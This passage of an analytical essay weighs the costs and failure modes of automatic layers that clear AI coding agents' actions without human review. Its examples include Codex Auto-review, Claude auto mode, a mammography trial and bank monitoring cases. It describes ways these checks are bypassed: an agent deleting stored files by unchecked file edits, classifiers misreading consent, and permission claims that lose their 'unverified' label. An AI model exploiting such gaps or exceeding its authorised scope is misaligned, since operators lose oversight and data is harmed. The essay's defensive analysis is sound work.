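The formula counts only people's working time. An agent that prompts for approval at 10 p.m. may wait until morning for an answer that takes 20 seconds, so clearing the action automatically saves 20 seconds of review and a night of waiting. Such waits also make *t* hard to measure from logs. Logs record when the prompt appeared and when the user answered, and the interval between them includes any time the user spent at lunch. Logs also omit the time people need to get back into whatever the prompt interrupted.

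### Why escalated actions take longer

Escalated actions take longer to review, on average, than actions in the old queue did, because the layer removes the easy ones. Suppose people review 100 actions at an average of 20 seconds each, or 2,000 seconds in total. Ten are hard and take two minutes each, or 1,200 seconds in total, and the other 90 take about 9 seconds each. A layer that clears those 90 has 90% coverage but saves only 40% of the review time. The average review now takes two minutes instead of 20 seconds, even though reviewers are working at the same speed.

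Each hard action may also take longer to review than before. A reviewer who gets a single prompt after an hour has to work out what the agent is doing, which they would already know if they had approved its last ten steps. A good approval screen also gives the reviewer more to read.

### Auto-review's funnel

OpenAI's Auto-review, the classifier that decides when its coding agent Codex may leave the sandbox, provides numbers to put into the formula. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

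- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox with no review.
- 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the classifier reviewed them.
- The classifier approved 713 of those and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI gives no review times, so the times below are assumptions. The audit of 5% of the approved requests is also an assumption.

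| Work for people | Actions | Assumed time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: approval prompts | 720 | 20 seconds | 240 minutes |
| After: escalated actions | 3 | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| After: audited actions | 36 | 1 minute | 36 minutes |

Review time falls from four hours to about 42 minutes, a saving of 3 hours and 18 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode, and in the snapshot the ratio is 240 to 1. People's working time in this example falls by a factor of less than six, mostly because the audit still takes time.

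The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each extra percentage point of auditing adds about 7 minutes, so auditing a third of the approved requests would cancel the entire saving. The table also includes no time for the four denials that Codex worked around. If all four were wrong and someone had to spend ten minutes on rework for each, the new total would be 82 minutes.

The old review time matters even more. If users had been approving prompts by reflex in 3 seconds each, the original queue would have taken only 36 minutes, and the layer with its audit would take slightly longer. The team then couldn't claim to have saved four hours of review. The layer could still be worthwhile, since 36 careful audits may protect the user better than 720 reflexive clicks.

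### The sandbox's share of the saving

The sandbox accounts for most of the actions that nobody reviews. If people had to approve all 10,000 actions at 20 seconds each, they would need about 55.6 hours. The sandbox would save 51.6 of those hours, and the classifier would save another 3.3 after subtracting the time people spend on escalations and the audit. A team that already uses Codex's manual mode has the sandbox, so switching to Auto-review would save it only the 3.3 hours.

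An approval rate that includes actions the classifier never reviewed can make the classifier look better than it is. OpenAI reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions, including those inside the sandbox, which don't need the classifier's approval. A classifier that denied all 720 requests would still score 92.8% on this measure.

The split also depends on how tightly the organisation restricts the sandbox, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. If a team let the sandbox reach a few trusted websites and this halved the number of requests, the classifier would save about half as much time, even though it worked as well as before.

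Actions inside the sandbox can still do harm, for example by deleting files in the project, and the audit in the table doesn't cover them. Auditing 5% of them at a minute each would take 7.7 hours, more than twice the time the classifier saves. A team would have to audit a much smaller share, or rely on version control and backups.

### A simulated security team

In security operations, a layer that clears alerts automatically can cut the number of reviews and still leave the organisation worse off. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026), a single-author preprint, simulates a 200-person company with computer systems modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own. In the simulation, software combines weak warning signs about a person or machine into alerts, and a language model judges each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review.

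Canale compared two main ways of responding to the alerts. In one, a person reviews every alert, after a delay that depends on working hours. In the other, the system isolates the affected account or machine if the model is at least 80% confident that the alert is malicious, closes the alert if the model classifies it as benign, and sends the rest to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic response |
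|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16 |
| Automatic actions per day against harmless activity | None | 2 |

Automatic response removed 92% of the reviews but contained 15 fewer attacks. Over the scored period of a day and a half, it avoided about 105 reviews, or seven for each additional attack it failed to contain. Assuming ten minutes per review, that saved 17.5 hours, a benefit that one serious breach could easily outweigh. Wrongful actions also do harm; in one example, the system isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Requiring 95% confidence before isolating anything reduced wrongful actions only from 2 a day to 1.3.

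Automatic response's faster containment time is partly misleading because each median covers only the attacks that were contained. The detection software raised alerts on 39 attacks. People contained 32 of them, while automatic response contained 17, fewer than half. If uncontained attacks count as taking infinitely long, the median time over all 39 is infinite with automatic response but finite with human review.

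The simulated reviewer may be better than a real one, since Canale describes a delay but no fatigue. Attacks are also far more common in the simulation, at about 49 a day, than in a real company. With fewer attacks, the layer would avoid many more reviews for each attack it missed, but it could still miss the same share of attacks.

### Limiting what the model may close

Many of the losses came from alerts that the model wrongly judged benign. In a related experiment on the same simulated run, Canale let a model close alerts but not isolate anything. Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite cut them to 2.7. But Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and flash-lite did so for 17 (44%), so analysts would never have seen those attacks. The models closed an even larger share of the individual alerts that showed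 an attack, but some of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

Canale then added a fixed rule that let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. With this rule, flash-lite lost 11 attacks instead of 17, and false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. The rule was well worth using, because it added only about one false alarm for each attack recovered over the scored period.

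A more complete design sends high-risk alerts and rare, severe warnings directly to analysts, bypassing the model. Canale tested it on three simulated runs, in which the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The fixed policy guaranteed that 102 of the 127 would reach an analyst, leaving 25 that depended on the model. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. But with so few cases, the true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, and the model lost four attacks on three new runs.

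The policy was only partly responsible for this result. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but every attack had another alert that stayed open, because the new detection software raised alerts on each account and machine that an attack touched. In one run, the same model kept 37% of attacks with the older detection software and 67% with the newer, at the same number of false alarms. The rule on what the model could close prevented four attacks from being missed across the three runs.

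Those additional alerts also take time to review. Canale groups the alerts about one person or machine over 24 hours into a single case file. With Gemini 4 in place, analysts still had about 91 files a day to open, and fewer than 5 of them contained no attack. A team that counted only false alarms would miss nearly all of this work, though a real company with few attacks would have far fewer files containing attacks.

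### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) measured the reviews saved and what happened to the patients afterwards. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 or that the software failed to score.

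*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload for the whole trial. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 versus 109,692). Sending every mammogram to one reader would have saved at most about half of the readings. The reduction came close to that limit because only 7.2% of the AI group's mammograms scored 10.

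The rate of consensus meetings, where two radiologists discuss a mammogram that a radiologist is unsure about, was nearly the same in both groups (3.8% and 3.7%). So the layer didn't shift work to these meetings, as it might have if radiologists reading alone had asked for more of them. The workload figures include the readings made at the meetings.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's interim analysis of about 80,000 women, counted readings but didn't measure the time saved. It estimates that the work would take one radiologist 4.6 months less, assuming 50 readings an hour. The true saving could be smaller, because the software removed second readings of lower-risk images, which are probably the quickest to read. AI support may not speed up each reading either. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations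 from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which radiologists took 149 seconds per examination with AI and 146 without it.

### Cancers found after screening

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the final results.

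| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the lower workload. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the standard. For every 10,000 women, it saved about 9,200 readings, and the change in interval cancers was plausibly anywhere from six fewer to three more.

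The trial therefore doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reprints the study's publicity, presents the result as a 12% reduction. There were 82 cases with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial also can't separate the effect of removing one reader from that of helping the other. The software marked suspicious areas on mammograms it scored 8 or higher and showed radiologists the risk score. According to an older meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, two readers find about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. The AI group nevertheless had 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 than the control group. Radiologists may have missed some cancers because of the sorting, but found more than enough others with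 the help of the marks and scores to make up for it. An organisation that copied only the sorting could get a worse result.

The trial also did not test clearing mammograms without any reader. In the interim analysis, radiologists found only 6 cancers among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. These women made up three-quarters of the AI group. Skipping their readings would have cut the remaining workload by roughly two-thirds, but might have missed up to 6 of the 244 cancers found at screening.

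*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis is a real possibility, because the AI group had 68 cancers that hadn't yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. The concern is less serious because half of the increase in the main type of these early cancers was in the most aggressive grade, and none was in the least aggressive.

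### Why outcomes are stronger evidence than avoided prompts

Counting avoided prompts doesn't show whether a clearing layer is safe, because a layer that cleared everything would avoid every prompt. If Transpara had given low scores to many mammograms with visible cancers, the trial would have saved at least as many readings, but more women would probably have developed interval cancers. Those cancers are found when a woman falls ill, even if neither the software nor the radiologist noticed anything, so the layer's mistakes don't keep them out of the count.

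Random assignment made the two groups of women alike except for chance differences. The 16 radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the difference is unlikely to come from better doctors working in one group. However, the radiologists knew which group's mammograms they were reading, which could have affected how carefully they worked.

A comparable trial for a coding agent would randomly assign accounts to manual approval or automatic clearing. Months later, people who didn't know each account's assignment would count the lost data, leaked passwords and outages that the agent had caused. The trial would have to be large. MASAI recorded only 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women, which was barely enough to rule out a 20% increase. If serious harm occurred in 1 of every 10,000 coding sessions, the trial would need about 1.75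 million sessions to record 175 cases. A large vendor could run a trial of that size, but most of its customers couldn't.

### Vendors' productivity claims

No published claim about productivity gains from automatically clearing coding agents' actions comes close to this standard. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported that users of auto mode at the Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). The announcement doesn't explain how the company made the comparison, and describes no control group. Developers who write the most code have the most prompts to avoid, so they may have been the most likely to switch on auto mode, and they may already have been shipping more pull requests. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the extra pull requests might be smaller or need more fixes.

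More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. If a team goes from 40 a week to 50 and each takes a colleague half an hour to review, the team spends an extra five hours a week on review, which a count of permission prompts doesn't include.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That would mean about 89% fewer interruptions per hour of the agent's work, but it is weak evidence of how much review time people save, because a mode with no permission checks would do even better on this measure.

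One of the customers, the software company Gusto, found that the classifier had denied at least one action in roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At the false-block rate of 0.4% that Anthropic published in March, a session with 26 harmless commands has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. To rule this out, Gusto would need to check how many of the denials were correct.

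The customers' accounts are more useful for showing what people still choose to review. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's comments on colleagues' pull requests before they go out. An engineer at Gusto approves each step himself when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their experience may not be typical.

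A vendor introducing a new default could get much better evidence by randomly choosing which accounts receive it first. It could then compare merged pull requests, hours of review and later reversals between those accounts and the ones still waiting.

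## How clearing rules fail

Automatic clearing saves time because nobody looks at the cleared actions, so its mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. A rule also repeats its mistakes more consistently than a reviewer does. Suppose an agent proposes the same harmful command ten times. An allow rule that matches the command will clear it every time. If a reviewer instead has a 13.6% chance of stopping it each time, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, and the chances are independent, there is a 77% chance that someone stops the command at least once and can then warn colleagues or write a block rule.

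A classifier may give different verdicts on similar commands, but every user's copy runs the same model with mostly the same instructions, so an error that affects one user probably affects many. One correction can fix all the later cases, but someone has to find the error first.

### Actions that never reach the classifier

A layer can miss a harmful action by never sending it to the classifier. Auto mode in Claude Code, for example, clears most file edits inside the project without a check. To test what this lets through, Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in April 2026. The requests covered four kinds of routine work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files.

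The requests varied in how specific they were, how many objects they seemed to cover and whether they concerned a low-stakes or high-stakes system. A fixed policy used details such as the ticket number and the owner to determine which objects the user had authorised the agent to change in each request. The agent worked in an isolated container with imitation command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a second model judged whether each one stayed within the authorised set.

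| Actions | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, cleared | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits (never checked) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Actions the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode cleared 115 of the 142 harmful actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). File edits made up 36.8% of all actions, and all the harmful edits went through because the classifier never checked them. The agent bypassed the check unintentionally. When it couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the project file that listed the stored files instead.

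The classifier missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it checked (70.3%). If it had also checked the edits and missed the same share of them, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81.0% to 70.3%. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it checked, although the agent sometimes retried blocked commands one by one, which inflated that count.

The classifier likely misses harmful actions partly because it doesn't see tool outputs, such as the list that shows who owns a job. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to how broad a command looks instead. It missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was at its broadest. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because the two confidence intervals overlap (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), although the researchers write that they don't, and the trend is weaker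 and less regular within individual tasks.

These results are consistent with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic published, because the two tests used different cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had noticed the problem in each case. Ji and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised objects with similar names next to each other, which makes the boundary much harder to see. The miss rate in practice depends on how common each kind of case is. If a tenth of overstepping actions resembled the checked actions in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the classifier would miss about 22%.

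The test has several limits. It used one model, four kinds of synthetic task and the version of auto mode available in April. The share of file edits was high partly because the agent often couldn't find the proper command. In an ordinary software project, editing a text file doesn't delete anything from cloud storage, although it can if the file configures live infrastructure.

The labels are also uncertain. A person who checked 50 of them disagreed with the model on six. At that rate, they would disagree with about 30 of the 253 labels. But even if all 30 were harmless actions that the model counted as misses, the overall miss rate would still be about 76%.

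An operator can find this kind of gap by comparing the log of changes with the log of classifier decisions. Ji and colleagues confirmed theirs this way, finding edits marked as allowed with no record of a classifier call. A builder can close the gap by choosing which actions to check based on what they change, regardless of the tool used. The classifier would then check edits to files that control running systems, but not edits to ordinary source code. OpenAI's Auto-review leaves a larger area unchecked, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may take actions inside the sandbox that never reach the classifier.

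### Commands that do different things in different projects

Even a classifier that checks every command may be unable to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete compiled files and rebuild a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes. It might be the build folder in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's classifier can assess a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but not one that was already in the project.

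The researchers built 102 tasks in which a routine command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a safe tool. Under six existing approval systems, the harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the system. Systems that judged only the text tended to treat the dangerous and harmless versions alike.

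The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox with no network access. It gives the classifier a short report of which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. If the classifier blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 1.0% of their harmless counterparts. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, the harm rate with Caper was 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other systems.

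The developers ran these tests themselves, once per task, and also built the first benchmark. Their version of auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results don't describe Anthropic's product. But the twins are convincing evidence that a classifier sometimes needs to know what a command actually does. The method works best for local changes, because a sandbox can't undo a sent email or a change to an outside system.

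### Allow rules that are too broad

A user who is tired of approving Python commands may write a rule that clears every command beginning with `python`. Python can delete files, send data and start other programs, so the rule clears almost anything the agent might do.

Anthropic's published figures for June 2026 show that 5% of users had a rule that cleared any shell command and another 43% had one that cleared an interpreter. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of the 49.5% who had written a shell rule by hand. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that clears almost anything. If they cover only those who wrote rules, about 24% of active users had such a rule. The share of users with handwritten rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

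The same problem occurs at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections switched off.

When a rule clears more than its author intended, the author may not notice, because matching commands run without a prompt. The author may remember the rule as permission to run tests, while the agent has since used it to change a database. An organisation can find such cases by listing the commands each rule has cleared and asking its author whether they meant to allow them.

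Anthropic suspends such broad rules in auto mode, but they stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to get past a hard block rule also restores the old Python rule for everything else the agent does until they switch back. Deleting the broad rules would be safer, but people who use manual approval would again get many prompts.

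### Misread consent

A classifier can recognise that an action is dangerous and still clear it by wrongly concluding that the user authorised it. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were of this kind. Its classifier first compares an action with the block rules, then looks for an exception, and finally considers what the user authorised. These misses happened at the last step, when the classifier found apparent approval, such as "clean up the PR", and didn't check whether it covered an action with such serious effects.

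Anthropic had tried to prevent such mistakes by instructing the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

On Anthropic's real cases, about 60% of the misses come from the stage where the model reasons about an action it has already flagged. These errors are also hard to spot afterwards, because an auditor may accept the same explanation that led the classifier to clear the action, such as that the user asked for a cleanup.

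Requiring more precise permission reduces the risk. For an irreversible action, the layer could accept only a message that names the action and its target, and could let the permission expire once the agent has used it. A user who approved one deletion would then have to approve the next. This would bring back some prompts, but only for actions that can't be undone. If no request could justify an action, a block rule that the user can't override removes the need to check for consent.

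### Claims that lose their "unverified" label

Permission is even harder to judge when the classifier doesn't see the user's words. In some systems, one model proposes an action, a second summarises the proposal, a third stores a shortened version, and a classifier uses that version to decide whether to clear the action. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied what happens when this process keeps a claim of permission but drops the warning that nobody has verified it.

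Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with verified permission, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Each action came with one of four notes. One made no claim about permission, one called the action authorised but marked the claim as unverified, one simply called it authorised, and one marked the permission as verified. The table shows how often five of the eleven models approved the actions.

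| Model | No claim | Marked unverified | No label | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a claim of permission wasn't labelled as unverified, the models treated it almost exactly like a verified one. Some models ignored the label even when it was present. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4.0% of the actions when the note made no claim, but 99.4% when the note called them authorised and labelled the claim as unverified.

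Ordinary processing often removes the warning. In Hu's tests, summarisers dropped it from 10–13% of their outputs, and models that shortened notes for storage dropped it from 36–90%. When Hu ran the whole chain, the approval rate for risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the classifier.

The low starting rates are less impressive than they look, because with the warning in place the three classifiers also refused 47% to 100% of harmless requests. After the chain had run, they refused none. The warning made them more cautious about everything but didn't help them tell harmless requests from risky ones.

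A better summariser helped only a little. It kept the wording of the warning in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but the classifiers still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. In the examples Hu gives, the summary states that the action is authorised and mentions the lack of verification only at the end, where the caveat no longer clearly applies to the claim. Telling the classifier to reject unverified permission worked for two models, made a third worse and led a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests.

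Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim. Every component would pass this field on, and the classifier would read it directly. Ordinary software could then escalate any action whose field isn't set to "verified", regardless of the summary. Hu didn't build or test such a system. The models in the study were mostly small, and newer classifiers may handle the warnings better.

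### Rules that suit the institution

An organisation can also choose a bad rule because it wants fewer reviews. Two American banks did this, and both settled with the authorities in February 2018. Their cases involved transaction-monitoring rules that people wrote or configured, not learned models or AI agents. At both banks, software produced alerts about unusual activity, and staff decided whether to send the government a suspicious activity report.

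Rabobank's California subsidiary kept a "Verified List" of customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bank Pleads Guilty, Pays Historic Penalty for Concealing Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2018) explains that staff were not to review a listed customer's transactions any further, even if the transactions set off an alert or the customer's activity had changed dramatically. The bank also told staff to add accounts aggressively, and the list grew from fewer than 10 customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 in 2012.

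The bank wanted such a list partly because it had few reviewers. Three people had to review about 2,300 alerts, according to a legal summary published by JD Supra. The bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct its regulator and forfeited about $369 million.

In effect, the list was a very broad allow rule. It depended on who the customer was rather than what the transaction did, and it overrode the alerts. A safer design would have sent even a trusted customer's transaction to a reviewer if it raised a serious alert.

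Each month, U.S. Bank's software gave accounts and customers a risk score and raised alerts on those with the highest scores, up to a fixed number. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the bank cut this number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped alerts from six of the 22 additional rules that searched for suspicious patterns. As late as 2012, the bank had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

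A cap on monthly reviews is more dangerous than a risk threshold because it leaves more risky accounts unreviewed when risk rises. Suppose 800 accounts deserve review in a normal month. A cap of 500 leaves at least 300 of them unreviewed, and at least 1,100 if the number of such accounts doubles to 1,600. A fixed threshold would produce more alerts instead, and managers would see from the growing backlog that they need more staff.

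Limiting reviews to what people can handle can be reasonable, since overloaded reviewers miss more, but U.S. Bank had evidence that its cap was far too low. Its investigators examined samples of activity just below the thresholds for review. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports that between 25% and 80% of the tested transactions should have led to a suspicious activity report. At those rates, reviewing more cases would clearly have been worthwhile. Employees asked for lower thresholds and more resources, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

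Another rule suppressed repeat alerts. After one of the pattern searches raised an alert on an account, none of them could raise another on it for 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. The rule blocked alerts on some of the accounts the bank had most reason to watch. A consultant estimated that it had kept the bank from investigating as many as 6,000 worthwhile alerts in 2013. A clearing layer would make the same mistake if it stopped flagging a command because it had flagged the same command recently.

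The monitoring software also never checked Western Union transfers that non-customers sent from the bank's branches, much as auto mode leaves file edits unchecked. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers worth $582 million, about half of them from non-customers.

After regulators intervened, the bank re-examined several six-month periods without these restrictions. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. About 9% of the additional alerts led to a report. This was a far smaller share than in the earlier tests, probably because those tests sampled the highest-scoring activity below the limits. The true number of missed reports is higher, since the bank re-examined only part of the time the restrictions applied.

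The bank's parent company accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts and agreed to pay $528 million. The bank agreed to pay another $70 million to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. Regulators and his own subordinates had warned him about the caps, which had been in place for at least five years.

A company that runs AI agents could face the same temptation. If managers judge a clearing layer by how few prompts it produces, its operators can improve the figure by loosening a threshold, and the harm may not appear for months. One safeguard is for the company to require, for every change that reduces reviews, a written estimate of how much more harm would be missed and approval from someone who doesn't pay for the reviewers.

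### Harmless actions that add up to harm

Checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Suppose a company keeps three copies of a database, and a rule clears the deletion of any copy as long as another exists. Three agents each propose to delete a different copy at the same moment. Every deletion passes the check, and the company loses its data.

The cost rule for setting a threshold doesn't solve this problem. Clearing many actions with tiny expected losses can be reasonable if the losses simply add up, but here the first two deletions do almost no harm and the third destroys everything. An estimate for a single deletion will miss this unless it accounts for what the other agents are doing.

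US banking law deals with a similar problem by requiring banks to report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, even if each one is smaller. But U.S. Bank didn't combine information about a customer from its different business lines, so its risk ratings never reflected the whole relationship. It also filed some reports late, including reports of structuring, in which people split up cash transactions to avoid being reported.

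Auto mode checks a few combinations of actions. Its classifier evaluates commands joined on one line as a single action, and it reviews everything a subagent did before the main agent receives the results. That review can reveal a harmful sequence, but only after the subagent has carried it out. Neither check covers separate agents working on the same system.

A layer can limit cumulative harm by keeping running totals, such as records read, files deleted or dollars spent, and escalating any action that would take a total over its limit. The totals should cover every agent that can affect the same system, because otherwise a new session would reset the count. These limits will interrupt some legitimate large jobs, and they work only for quantities that someone thought to count. In the database example, the layer would need to reserve the last copy before it cleared either of the other deletions.

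### Changed conditions

A rule that was safe when someone wrote it can become dangerous without anyone changing it. In June 2010, the Mexican government announced restrictions on cash transactions in US dollars at Mexican banks. According to JD Supra, Rabobank then saw large increases in cash deposits at its branches in Southern California. The increases were a strong reason to reconsider which customers deserved less scrutiny, but the bank's Verified List exempted customers on it from scrutiny even when their activity changed dramatically.

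A rule that lets a coding agent run `npm test` without review clears whatever the project currently defines as its tests. If a colleague later adds a step that resets a shared database, the rule will clear that too. Other changes affect all the clearing rules. A new model may propose actions that the old one never did, or a company may connect a test system to live customer data.

Even an improvement to the classifier can introduce new misses. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had tested it with synthetic attacks. In a second test on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, so the change was worthwhile. But a team that had confirmed that the old version blocked a set of dangerous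 commands couldn't assume that the new one would block them all.

A sudden change in what a rule clears is a warning sign. If a rule that usually clears 20 actions a day starts clearing 400, or starts matching commands on a different server, someone should find out why. An organisation can also give each rule an expiry date and suspend it whenever the script, tool or permission it depends on changes. At Rabobank, even a simple rule that removed customers from the list when their cash deposits doubled would have sent many changed accounts back to reviewers.

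People may also exploit a clearing layer deliberately, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

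## Testing the layer and auditing what it clears

No clearing layer is guaranteed to stop every harmful action, so an organisation has to measure how often its own layer clears harmful actions. It can learn part of this before release by testing the layer on past actions and running it alongside reviewers. After release, it has to audit a sample of the actions that ran without review. Both are difficult because serious harm is rare, so a small test or audit may find none even if the layer lets some through.

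### Releasing the layer in stages

A staged release limits the damage an untested layer can do:

1. Replay: run the layer on logged actions and compare its verdicts with what reviewers decided and what happened afterwards.
2. Sandbox tests: let the agent and the layer work together in an isolated copy of the system.
3. Shadow mode: record the layer's verdicts on live actions while people continue to make the decisions.
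4. Limited release: let the layer clear one class of action in a small share of sessions.
5. Widening: add sessions or another class once the evidence supports it.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help run computer services, recommends a similar order and says a team should claim no more for a system than its highest completed stage supports. Few systems have reached the highest stage. Of the 22 language-model systems the survey examined, only two could change a live service without approval, and neither had controlled evidence of better outcomes in production.

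Replay is easy and safe, but past approvals are poor labels because many of them reflect habit. Someone should re-judge the actions on which the layer and the reviewer disagreed, and a sample of those on which they agreed. Replay also can't show how the agent would have reacted to a different verdict. If the layer had blocked the fifth action in a session, the agent would probably have done something different next, but the log contains only what it did after that action was allowed.

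Sandbox tests can show whether the layer holds actions back. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them, but an audit found scripts that let actions through when a component was missing. A team can look for such gaps by switching off the classifier, letting requests time out and rejecting an action, then checking each time that nothing ran. It should do this in an isolated copy of the system, because the action runs if the test fails.

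Shadow mode finds problems that sandbox tests miss. In an experiment on upgrades to embodied agents (AI systems that control a body such as a robot), *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that sandbox tests caught 60% of the detected faults and shadow mode caught 40%. Unstable retries, for example, appeared only under live timing.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow test of software that checks a live agent's output. One rule flagged repeated sentences as a sign of made-up content. On the first day it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately share, an error that would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule, and the software then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This is good evidence that false alarms are infrequent, but it doesn't show that the software catches real faults, because software that never flags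 anything would have had the same record. The evidence that it does catch them comes from a separate test, where it caught all the faults, but there were only six.

During shadow mode, the agent never receives a refusal from the layer, and reviewers still see every prompt. The team therefore needs a limited release to learn how the agent and the reviewers behave once the layer makes decisions.

### Widening one class at a time

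The first class of actions to clear without review should be frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically, such as restarting a test server. Frequent actions provide evidence quickly, and mistakes in reversible ones do little harm. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends starting with narrow allow and deny rules for actions that the team understands well and still sending ambiguous ones to reviewers.

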